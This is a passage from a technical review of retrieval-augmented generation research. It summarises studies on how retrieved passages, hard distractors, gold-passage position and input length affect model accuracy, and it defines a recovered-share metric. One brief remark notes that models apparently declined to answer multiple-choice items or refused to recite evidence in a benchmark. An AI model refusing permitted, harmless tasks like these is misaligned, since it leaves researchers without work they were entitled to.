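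Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy changed little, from 63.3 percent with 256,000 tokens to 60.9 percent with two million, a range no other model family in the study could reach. However, Google's safety filter blocked more of the Google questions as inputs grew. Leng and colleagues left blocked questions out of the accuracy score, so the scores for longer inputs cover fewer of these questions.

### Why weak retrievers gain more from extra passages

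In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why accuracy fell more with the better retriever, based on the ratio of signal to noise. Suppose each question has one relevant passage and a perfect retriever always ranks it first. A second passage then adds only noise. If a weak retriever's first passage misses the answer, more passages may add signal.

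The three-part equation gives the same result. A strong retriever starts with a high $R$, so it has little recall to gain, and any loss in reading accuracy affects most of the questions. A weak retriever has more recall to gain, and a loss in reading accuracy affects fewer questions.

Killingback and colleagues' own results fit the theory, though only for small readers (135 million and 1 billion parameters) and one to five passages. With BM25, accuracy rose fairly steadily up to five passages. It peaked at about three passages with ColBERT, a stronger neural retriever, and at one or two with the retriever they built, which was stronger still.

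One comparison in the paper suggests that running out of new answers does not fully explain the results. With passages from its own retriever, the smaller reader answered 34.3 percent of the Google questions correctly from one passage and 30.9 percent from four. With passages from ColBERT, the weaker retriever, its accuracy rose from 29.7 to 33.3 percent, so it did better with ColBERT at four passages. Running out of new answers explains why accuracy stops rising, but the stronger retriever's top four passages should still contain at least as many answers as ColBERT's. Its distractors may have reduced the reader's accuracy more.

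Jin and colleagues tested that possibility by giving three models one gold passage plus a growing number of distractors, so that the answer was always present. Accuracy generally fell as distractors were added, and it fell more with distractors retrieved by e5 than with those retrieved by BM25 or chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones. Both explanations are probably right. A strong retriever finds most of the relevant passages early, and the passages it returns after that closely resemble the answer.

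### Later models with up to 200 passages

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. The retriever searched 609 articles, about 1.2 million tokens, and returned chunks of 256 tokens. The table shows, in percent, how often the retriever found every needed fact and how often each model answered correctly. The last row shows results without retrieval, when the models received every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 others.

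| Chunks | Every fact retrieved | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 58 | 24 | 38 |
| 10 | 28 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| 25 | 44 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| 50 | 58 | 72 | 56 | 58 |
| 100 | 64 | 74 | 58 | 58 |
| 200 | 90 | 78 | 68 | 70 |
| Needed articles plus 20 | 100 | 82 | 68 | 80 |

None of the curves turns down, even at 200 chunks, or about 51,000 tokens. Because there are only 50 questions, each score has a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 14 points either way. The overall upward trend is clearer than the change from one number of chunks to the next. Sonnet 4.5 got 22 more questions right with 200 chunks than with four.

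Finding some of the evidence was much easier than finding all of it. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82 percent of the 2,255 questions, and every needed fact for 19 percent. A retriever that scores well on the first measure can therefore still miss evidence needed to answer most multi-document questions.

GPT-5's results also show how large $q$ can be. With four chunks, the retriever found every fact for 14 percent of the questions, but GPT-5 answered 58 percent correctly. Even if it got all of that 14 percent right, it must also have got at least 51 percent of the other questions right. Some of those answers probably came from memory or partial evidence, and some from guessing, since many of the questions ask for a comparison with few possible answers.

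A larger test of three open-weight models, with 200 questions and intervals of about 6 to 7 points either way, had similar results. Increasing the number of chunks from 10 to 200 raised GLM-5.2's score from 53.0 to 72.5 percent and GPT-OSS-120B's from 47.5 to 67.5 percent, but Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's only from 43.5 to 51.0 percent. When the models also had to cite the lines they used, Nemotron scored 28.5 percent at both settings. All three models had access to the same passages, so how much a system gains from better coverage depends on the model that reads them.

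The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this experiment can support. With ten chunks, the three commercial models scored 22 to 36 points lower than when given the needed articles. The gap shrank to between 0 and 10 points at 200 chunks, where coverage was nearly complete, as expected if retrieval were the main problem. But the retriever had to search all 609 articles, while the comparison guaranteed the right ones. As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, the gap therefore combines the difficulty of finding the right articles with that of finding the relevant passages inside them.

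Their second experiment avoids the mismatch. Five models answered questions about one research paper in a set of eleven, using either the full set or the retriever's three highest-ranked paragraphs from it. On the 38 answerable questions, the models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the full set than with the better of two ways of presenting the paragraphs. On the 12 unanswerable questions, where the models should have declined to answer, all five did better with the paragraphs. GPT-5's average over all 50 questions was higher with three paragraphs, 0.55 against 0.48. Chance can strongly affect results from so few questions, but the reversal shows that the best amount of text can depend on how many questions have no answer in the collection.

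### Questions that draw on most of a collection

Some questions need far more than two to four facts. *CorpusQA* asks, for example, how many companies in a set of financial reports took in more net cash from financing than from operations. A model that misses one report may get the count wrong. The benchmark has 329 questions at each of four collection sizes, and the larger collections contain hundreds of documents. Its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are below, in percent. The memory agent reads the collection in pieces and keeps running notes.

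| Collection size (tokens) | Full text | Retrieved chunks | Memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 80.2 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| 1 million | 50.7 | 17.4 | 45.0 |
| 4 million | does not fit | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| 10 million | does not fit | 1.2 | 11.1 |

Sampling error is at most about 5 points on each score, so chance doesn't explain retrieval's lower scores. At the two largest sizes, the retriever often returned fewer chunks than there were documents, which made a correct answer impossible. Retrieving more chunks would help here in a way it wouldn't for a question with only one relevant chunk.

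The fall from 80.2 to 50.7 percent with the full text is harder to interpret. The questions stay the same in a curve over k, but in CorpusQA a larger collection also means more companies to count and compare. A human expert's score also dropped, from 75 to 50 percent between the same two sizes, on 12 questions each. The extra text is mostly evidence, so we can't learn much from these scores about how models cope with irrelevant documents. The scores also come from a 2025 model, and newer ones may do considerably better.

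Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in which reading far more material beat searching selectively, in *Taking the Pulse of Enterprise Workflows*. Their benchmark, PULSE, has 1,573 questions about 30 synthetic company projects, recorded in chats, meetings, documents and code changes. A typical question is which promises are still open. To answer it, a model has to find each promise and any later record that fulfilled it, so one missing message can reverse the answer.

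The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered under each condition. Most questions call for a list, which Ding and colleagues scored by F1 over its items:

| Material supplied | Share of needed records included | Share of supplied records that were needed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the model's own searches | 50.2% | 6.7% | 31.4 |
| Full project history up to the date in question | 99.8% | 2.5% | 52.9 |
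| Only the needed records | 100% | 100% | 66.9 |

Giving the model the full history instead of having it search nearly doubled the share of needed records in the input but made the input less relevant on average. F1 still rose by 21.5 points (p < 0.001 in tests across the 30 projects), so in this setting missing evidence clearly hurt performance more than surplus text did. The surplus text also hurt performance, since removing it raised F1 by another 14 points. Part of the first gain may also have come from the model no longer having to plan searches, as in FanOutQA's evidence-provided setting.

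### Three pages, all pages or only the gold pages

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its 1,452 test questions are about charts, tables and mixed layouts in PDF files, which the models read as page images. Each question concerns one document, so the retriever chooses among pages rather than documents. A judge model graded the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

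| Model | Top 3 pages | All pages | Gold pages | All minus top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.1 | 28.2 | 39.1 | −8.8 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 66.4 | 53.2 | 73.9 | −13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.7 | 46.1 | 70.5 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 | −3.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 64.6 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.2 | +2.8 |
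| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74.9 | 78.9 | 81.2 | +4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 81.7 | +4.3 |

Reading every page lowered the scores of five models and raised those of three. GPT-5.5's difference could be zero, since its 95 percent interval runs from −1.1 to 2.5. The averages understate the differences between settings because the chart questions use single-page files, so their input is the same in all three settings. In the "all pages" setting, a model reads a document of more than eight pages in batches and then combines its findings, rather than reading it all in one very long prompt.

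The three models that gained are the only ones in the table that Sourati and colleagues paired with ColPali, the weaker of two page retrievers. Excluding charts, ColPali found 82.9 percent of gold pages in its top three, against 88.3 percent for the other retriever. As with BM25, extra pages can help more when the retriever misses more of the evidence. This difference probably explains only part of the gain. GPT-5.4, which the researchers also paired with ColPali but tested separately, scored 2.0 points lower with all pages than with the top three (interval −4.2 to 0.1), at about ten times the cost.

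The benefit of reading everything also shrank in longer documents. The three strongest models gained 5 to 8 points in documents of up to 100 pages, but only 1.6 to 3.5 points in longer ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy in documents of more than 20 pages, and lost 11.5 points in those of more than 100.

Because annotators had marked the gold pages, Sourati and colleagues could split the questions by whether the top three pages included all of them. With the charts left out, the top three pages included every gold page for 886 questions and missed at least one for 153. For GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, accuracy with the top three pages was 1.9 to 4.2 points below accuracy with the gold pages when no gold page was missing, and 35 to 39 points below when at least one was. Weighted by the number of questions, missing pages account for most of these models' loss.

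The two Gemini models show the opposite pattern. On questions with every gold page in the top three, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points (interval 21.8 to 30.2) and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 (16.5 to 23.4). These questions account for 83 to 88 percent of their total loss. In 87 percent of the errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. So even with the same documents and number of pages, whether retrieval or reading limits accuracy depends on the model reading the pages.

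Splitting by coverage removes missing evidence from the comparison, but the extra pages still lengthen the input and add potentially distracting content. The extra text is at most two pages, which is very little for models with million-token windows, so length is unlikely to explain the Gemini models' losses. Competing values on other pages of the same document are a more likely cause.

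## Controlled experiments on length, document count and competing passages

Adding retrieved passages changes several features of the input at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers instead assemble the input themselves, make sure it contains the answer, and change one feature while keeping the rest as constant as they can. The table shows the main designs and what each one does not hold constant.

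| What researchers change | What they keep the same | What changes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the gold passage | Question, documents, input length | Distance from the gold passage to the question |
| Number of distractors | Question, gold passage | Input length |
| Number of documents at a fixed length | Question, gold passages, input length | Length of each document |
| Amount of filler around the evidence | Question, evidence | Usually the distance from evidence to question |
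| How closely the distractors match the question | Question, gold passage, number and length of passages | Almost nothing |

### Moving the gold passage

Liu and colleagues' main experiment in *Lost in the Middle* used 2,655 Google search questions, each with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. They placed that paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages a neural retriever ranked highest among those without an accepted answer. The inputs averaged about 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens. A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer. The table shows percentage accuracy with 20 documents, by the position of the paragraph containing the answer.

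| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the gold passage was near the start or end of the input and least accurate when it was in the middle. When the passage was tenth of twenty documents, the model scored below the 56.1 percent it achieved with no documents. This pattern was much weaker in some other models. Accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 points for Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B mostly did better when the passage was near the start.

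Liu and colleagues tested whether accuracy dipped in the middle of the input because models treat earlier search results as more relevant. They shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. In another test, they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which raised every model's accuracy. The dip remained in both cases. The pattern also varied with model size. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, did best only when the answer was near the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion versions did best when it was near either end.

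The same data show what happens when the number of distractors grows. These are the scores of the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with a 16,000-token window, in percent:

| Documents | Gold passage first | Gold passage fifth | Gold passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 63.7 |

With the gold passage alone, the model scored 88.6 percent. Adding nine distractors after it lowered accuracy by 11.7 points. Going from 10 documents to 30 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points when the gold passage came first, and did not lower it when the gold passage came last. The retriever had ranked the first nine distractors as the closest matches to the question, and the next twenty matched it less well. If length were the main problem, adding the twenty should have lowered accuracy more than adding the nine.

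Liu and colleagues also tested two pairs of models that differ mainly in context window: GPT-3.5-Turbo with 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Claude 1.3 with 8,000 and 100,000. When both versions of a model received the same input, their scores were within 0.3 points of each other at every position. The larger window let GPT-3.5-Turbo take in thirty documents instead of twenty, but did not make it more accurate on twenty. These pairs come close to isolating the effect of window size, unlike the FanOutQA comparison.

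### The dip in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test on eight newer models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still showed a shallow U-shaped curve, but with 500 questions, a two-point gap between the best and worst of five positions could easily be chance. The researchers also ran two DeepSeek models with extended reasoning, and both had flatter curves in that mode.

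Li and colleagues' test was easier than the original because they drew the distractors at random from the same dataset. Larger dips appear with retrieved distractors, though in smaller or older models. In *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Vicuna-7B scored 58.0 percent with the gold passage first or last and 46.7 percent with it tenth. The paper also reports dips in Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports a U-shaped curve for three sizes of Qwen3, a family that looked fairly steady in the test with random distractors.

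Models that answer questions about images from retrieved text can have a different bias, favouring passages near the start. In *Lost at the End* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given ten passages and scored 45.2 percent with the gold passage first, 32.3 percent with it in the middle and 28.6 percent with it last. A 32-billion-parameter reader scored over 8 points higher at the two later positions but only 2.6 points higher at the first, so the gap narrowed but remained. *BERAG* (2026) also found that the newer Qwen3-VL strongly favoured a gold document among the first four of 20.

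Some studies of long inputs had found no dip in accuracy in the middle of the input. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest that this depends on how full the context window is. They tested six open-weight models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and filled between 6 and 100 percent of each. The dip was strongest when the input took up no more than half the window. Beyond that, the start of the input lost its advantage but the end did not, so accuracy rose toward the end. Earlier studies that found a dip had used short inputs, while those that found none had used around 100,000 tokens. The finding doesn't extend easily to the newest models, since twenty short passages fill only about 0.3 percent of a million-token window.

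Ma and colleagues argue that training data can create or remove a preference for certain positions. Suppose a model learns from examples that each contain one gold passage among distractors. The best it can do is to estimate the probability $r_j$ that slot $j$ holds the gold passage:

$$\log r_j = \log \pi(j) + \log \frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + c$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is how often slot $j$ held the gold passage in training. $F_1(x_j)$ is the likelihood of the document in slot $j$ if it is a gold passage, $F_{0,j}(x_j)$ is its likelihood if it is a distractor in that slot, and $c$ is the same for every slot. If the gold passage appears equally often in every slot and the distractors are shuffled, position has no effect on the estimate. If the training examples list distractors in the retriever's order, the most convincing wrong passages come first, and the model learns to give less weight to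 documents in the early slots.

To remove the bias, Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on 2,287 shuffled examples, using the model's own answers when it saw only the gold passage as targets, so the training taught it no new facts. On 735 held-out questions, accuracy rose from 46.7 to 61.1 percent with the gold passage tenth, and from 48.2 to 64.5 percent with it fifteenth. With the passage first, accuracy fell from 58.0 to 55.1 percent, which is within sampling error. The documents and input length stayed the same, so much of the loss in the middle came from the model's learned behavior rather than a fixed limit on how much text it could handle.

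Position also seems to matter less when the passages come from a real search. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) first moved one relevant passage among four weak distractors and found a gap of 3.7 points between the best and worst positions for Qwen2.5-7B. They then gave four models a retriever's top five passages in different orders, including some designed to put the most relevant passages in the model's best positions. No order did significantly better than random shuffling. They attribute this to the retriever also ranking hard distractors near the top, so an order that favours the relevant passages tends to favour the distractors too.

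### More documents in the same amount of text

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the input length constant. They used MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-hop questions that each come with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four paragraphs support the answer, and the rest are distractors on related topics. They cut each set to 15, 10 and 8 documents, and finally to the supporting ones alone. After each cut, they extended the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same articles until the input was as long as before. The supporting paragraphs stayed at similar positions.

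For the Ivy League question, the 20-document version of such a test might contain short extracts from the five needed articles and fifteen others, on topics such as Yale's finances or Columbia's hospitals. The version with the fewest documents would contain five much longer extracts.

The test covered two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, scored by F1. Llama and Gemma did better with fewer documents, and most models improved by 5 to 10 percent overall. Qwen2 hardly changed and scored slightly higher with 8 or 10 documents than with other counts. All six models had an F1 of 0.05 or less without any documents, so memorized answers can't account for these results.

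It is less clear that the number of documents itself causes the loss, because removing a distractor also changes the content. More text from the remaining articles, including those that contain the evidence, replaces the distractor. This added text may compete less with the evidence, or may even help the model understand it.

A further test suggests that competing passages, rather than extra documents in themselves, reduce accuracy. When Levy and colleagues replaced the related distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models improved as the number of documents rose, whereas random documents should also have hurt if the number alone were harmful. One possible reason for the improvement is that, in an input of fixed length, each random paragraph takes space that would otherwise go to surplus text from the supporting articles. When the question is about university endowments,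 a paragraph about a footballer is easier to tell apart from the answer than more text from the right article.

### Related and unrelated distractors

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested competition more directly in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. Every input had 20 passages of about 50 words each, including one gold passage. In the first version, the other 19 were hard distractors that BM25 had ranked near the top. In the second, the researchers kept four hard distractors and replaced the other 15 with passages from far down the ranking. They excluded any distractor that contained the answer. The table shows exact match in percent for two small open-weight models.

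| Reader | Gold passage only | 19 hard distractors | 4 hard, 15 low-ranked | Gain from replacement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) |

Qwen2.5's gain in exact match could be zero. Both models clearly improved on a looser measure, whether the response contained the answer anywhere. Phi-2 gained 7.0 points (interval 1.0 to 13.0) and Qwen2.5 gained 9.0 (2.5 to 15.5). The number of passages and the input length hardly changed, so these gains come from weaker competing passages.

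The replacement recovered only about a fifth of the exact-match accuracy that Phi-2 had lost and about 15 percent of what Qwen2.5 had lost. The rest of the loss could come from input length, the number of passages or the four hard distractors that remained. One or two of those may cause most of it.

With 80-word passages, the same replacement did not improve Qwen2.5's exact match and raised its F1 by only 0.02. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer passages keep more of the context around the answer, which makes the right passage easier to recognise. There was also little exact-match accuracy to recover. The 19 hard distractors had lowered it only from 31.0 to 29.5 percent, because the model did poorly even with the gold passage alone.

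A single hard distractor can lower accuracy even when the number of passages stays the same. In the five-passage test by Cuconasu and colleagues, replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by an average of 6.1 points when the hard distractor was third and 7.4 points when it was last. Amiraz and colleagues measured a similar loss for Llama-3.3-70B. Hard distractors are common in practice, since more than 60 percent of questions had at least one among the top ten passages from the stronger retrievers.

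In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) added randomly chosen documents to a gold document and were surprised to find that accuracy did not fall, and in some set-ups it rose. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced the original numbers, then updated the prompts, models and output limits. Accuracy rose substantially in every configuration, and adding random documents no longer helped. The replication attributes the original benefit to an interaction between the prompt, the output limits and the scoring, so the 2024 result is not a good reason to add random documents to a modern system.

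### Long inputs with evidence the model can recite

A model that answers badly from a long input may have failed to find the evidence, or found it and failed to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025; not the SagaScale group) tried to separate these two failures. They put all the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct.

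One task gave the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three of them. The others were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. None of them was a multi-document question. For the mathematics problems, the evidence included worked reasoning steps.

The researchers used three kinds of filler: Paul Graham's essays, whitespace and masked text. Whitespace carries almost no information. The model could not attend to the masked text, so this filler changed only the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

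| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: essays | Whitespace | Masked | Mistral 7B: essays | Whitespace | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
| Mathematics | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
| Programming | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

Llama's multiple-choice result is the clearest case of failing to use available evidence. Llama recited 97 percent of the problems exactly with or without 30,000 tokens of essays, but its accuracy fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent when the essays were added. The phrase "perfect retrieval" fits some other results less well. On the same task, Mistral's exact recitation fell by 28.9 points, more than its accuracy did. Recitation is also an imperfect test of retrieval, since a model that copies the evidence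 when asked to may still overlook it when asked only for the answer.

The masked filler rules out distraction, because the model never processes the filler's content. Distance could still explain the losses, since the question comes 30,000 positions after the evidence. Du and colleagues also put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The two models still lost 7 to 20 points at 30,000 tokens. On the addition task, the losses shrank from 48 to 20 points for Llama and from 28 to 17 for Mistral, so distance explains only part of the loss on that task.

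Larger commercial models coped much better. The table shows their changes with 30,000 tokens of whitespace, again in percentage points.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 0.0 | 0.0 | unreliable |
| Mathematics | −7.0 | +6.2 | −6.0 |
| Multiple choice | −1.0 | −3.9 | −67.6 |
| Programming | −3.1 | −1.8 | −4.8 |

Claude's multiple-choice score is an unreliable measure of its ability to answer the questions. The score fell 67.6 points to 14.6 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. A model that simply could not find the answer should do no worse than guessing. The prompt asked for only the number of the correct option, so Claude may often have declined to choose or replied in a form that the scoring missed.

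Claude's published scores on the addition task look like a copying error, because they match its programming scores at every length. Its starting score of 90.2 percent corresponds to solving 148 of the 164 programming problems, whereas every other model's score on the addition task is a whole number. The paper also calls the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its text and Claude 3.5 in its results.

Without the multiple-choice outlier and the duplicated row, none of the three commercial models lost more than 7 points at 30,000 tokens. But the padding for these models was only whitespace, and the researchers did not test whether they could recite the evidence because they sometimes refused to. The commercial results therefore show a small effect of length on some tasks but do not establish that the models had found the evidence.

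As a remedy, Du and colleagues first prompt the model to copy out the relevant evidence from the long input. They then give it only that copy and the question in a new prompt, so it answers from a short input. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the long input, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5 to 66.7 percent.

The remedy helped GPT-4o less on multi-document question answering. It added up to 2.6 points on one question set and up to 4.0 on a second, multi-hop set. On the second set, GPT-4o's score without the remedy fell from 71.2 percent at 4,000 tokens to 63.2 percent at 128,000. With the remedy it fell almost as much, from 73.2 to 65.4 percent. The model still has to find the right documents in the full input before it can copy them, and the length may hurt accuracy at that step. The two-point gain at 4,000 tokens also suggests that part of the benefit comes from going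 over the documents a second time.

Veseli and colleagues found stronger signs that locating the evidence is the main difficulty. They paired each question that required an inference with one that asked directly for a needed fact. Models got 72 to 82 percent of the inferences right when they had answered the direct question correctly, and 35 to 52 percent when they had not. Most of the effect of position also disappeared when models had answered the direct question correctly. But all the questions were true-or-false, so some correct answers to the direct questions were guesses. The remaining errors may also include the kind of failure that Du and colleagues describe.

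### Length compared with the difficulty of the question

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of length with those of three properties of the question and its evidence. They collected 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. They used a regression to estimate how each property was related to the score when the others, the source and the model stayed the same, but did not vary the properties experimentally.

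The first property, scope, is the share of the input that belongs to the evidence. The second, dispersion, measures how widely the evidence is scattered:

$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L} \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

$L$ is the input length, $S$ is the number of evidence tokens, and $H$ is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. If an input of 100,000 tokens contains 1,000 tokens of evidence spread over a stretch of 50,000, its scope is 0.01 and its dispersion is 49,000/99,000, or about 0.49. If the evidence formed one block, the dispersion would be zero.

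The third property, reasoning depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. The Ivy League question has at least three such steps: find the endowments, pick the four lowest, and look up the laureates at those universities. Asking about six universities instead of four would add lookups but not depth, because the model could do the lookups in any order.

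The table shows the estimated change in score when each property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile among questions from the same source.

| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

All four changes are small, and scope and depth matter about as much as length. The figure for length doesn't measure the effect of going from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, since questions from one source often have inputs of similar size. The models also differed, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring 1.55 points higher when scope was greater.

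Length mattered more when the evidence was scattered. The same increase in length was associated with a loss of 1.13 points for questions with low dispersion and 2.01 for those with high dispersion. The phrase "degrades sharply", used in the paper's abstract for the second case, is strong for a loss of about two points. Still, the 0.88-point difference between the two losses is statistically reliable (interval 0.32 to 1.45) and relevant to fan-out questions, whose evidence is scattered across articles by design.

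At a fixed length, scores were lower when scope was greater, even though greater scope means less irrelevant text. This is probably because questions with more evidence require the model to find and combine more information. The result need not contradict the experiments on distractors, since removing irrelevant text can make a given question easier even if other questions with mostly relevant input are hard.

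These are associations, and some of the measurements are rough. Qin and colleagues had two language models map out the reasoning behind each answer, and they assigned the same depth in only 65.6 percent of cases. Some patterns also depend on a single source. Questions with high dispersion and high depth scored 8.0 points below average, but 62 percent of them came from SciTrek, a benchmark that requires counting and comparing across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, the gap between high-dispersion questions with high and low depth shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8.

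### Why the estimates differ

Across the experiments, related text does more harm than unrelated text of the same length. This holds for the random distractors in *Lost in the Middle*, the replaced passages in Repantis and colleagues' study, and the random paragraphs in Levy and colleagues' study. Even among fillers unrelated to the task, essays hurt Llama and Mistral more than whitespace did on all four tasks.

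The experiments differ much more on how harmful length is by itself, partly because models respond differently. With the same 30,000 tokens of whitespace, Llama and Mistral lost between 7 and 48 points, while the commercial models mostly lost a few points or none. Size is one possible reason, but the commercial models were also trained differently. In Li and colleagues' position tests, the larger models were also generally steadier than the smallest.

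Levy and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, with scores falling more for larger models than for smaller ones as the number of documents rose. The smaller models often scored lower even without distractors, so their scores had less room to fall. Given only the supporting paragraphs for multi-hop questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of just 0.19, against 0.44 for the 70B version.

The loss from longer inputs also depends on the task. GPT-4o scored about 2 points lower on single-fact questions and 8 points lower on multi-hop questions at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace in the input, it still added three variables perfectly, while Llama lost half its accuracy on the same task. A loss measured on one task and model is therefore a poor guide to the loss on another. None of these studies varied length and competition separately for the same model on the same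 multi-document questions, so it isn't yet clear which has the larger effect.

FanOutQA's evidence-provided setting differs from all of these tests. Its average evidence set is nearly six times as long as the longest filler Du and colleagues used, and the needed facts are in several articles instead of one block. Most of the unneeded text comes from the same articles as the answers. An article on Cornell, for example, gives many numbers besides its count of laureates, including numbers of students, buildings and prizes, so this text is closer to a hard distractor than to whitespace or an unrelated essay.

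## Comparing answers with no documents, all documents and only the right ones

Two systems can get the same score with documents but depend on them to very different degrees. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with documents but score 0.10 and 0.50 without them. The documents add 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's. Most of the second system's score could have come from parametric knowledge or guessing.

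Subtracting the closed-book score shows how much the documents helped, but that gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. For example, two systems might each score 0.30 higher with a large set of documents than with none. If the gold passages alone would have raised the first system's score by 0.40 and the second's by 0.80, the first achieved three-quarters of the available improvement and the second achieved three-eighths.

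### The recovered share

Dividing the actual gain by the available gain gives the recovered share:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_{\text{context}} - S_{\text{closed}}}{S_{\text{gold}} - S_{\text{closed}}}$$

$S_{\text{context}}$ is the score with the documents under test, $S_{\text{closed}}$ is the closed-book score and $S_{\text{gold}}$ is the gold-only score. All three must come from the same model, questions and scoring rule. A share of 1 means the model did as well as with the gold passages alone, 0 means it did as well as with no documents, and a negative share means the documents made its answers worse.

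Liu and colleagues measured all three scores in *Lost in the Middle*. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1 percent of the questions correctly with no documents and 88.3 percent with only the gold passage, so the passage could add 32.2 points. With ten documents, the model scored 76.8 percent when the gold passage came first and 61.2 percent when it came fifth:

$$\frac{76.8 - 56.1}{32.2} \approx 0.64 \qquad \frac{61.2 - 56.1}{32.2} \approx 0.16$$

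Moving the passage lowered accuracy by a fifth and the recovered share by three-quarters. The next table gives the same calculation for all four models, with scores in percent.

| Model | Closed-book | Gold-only | Ten documents, gold fifth | Recovered share, gold first | Gold fifth | Gold last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 61.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 58.9 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
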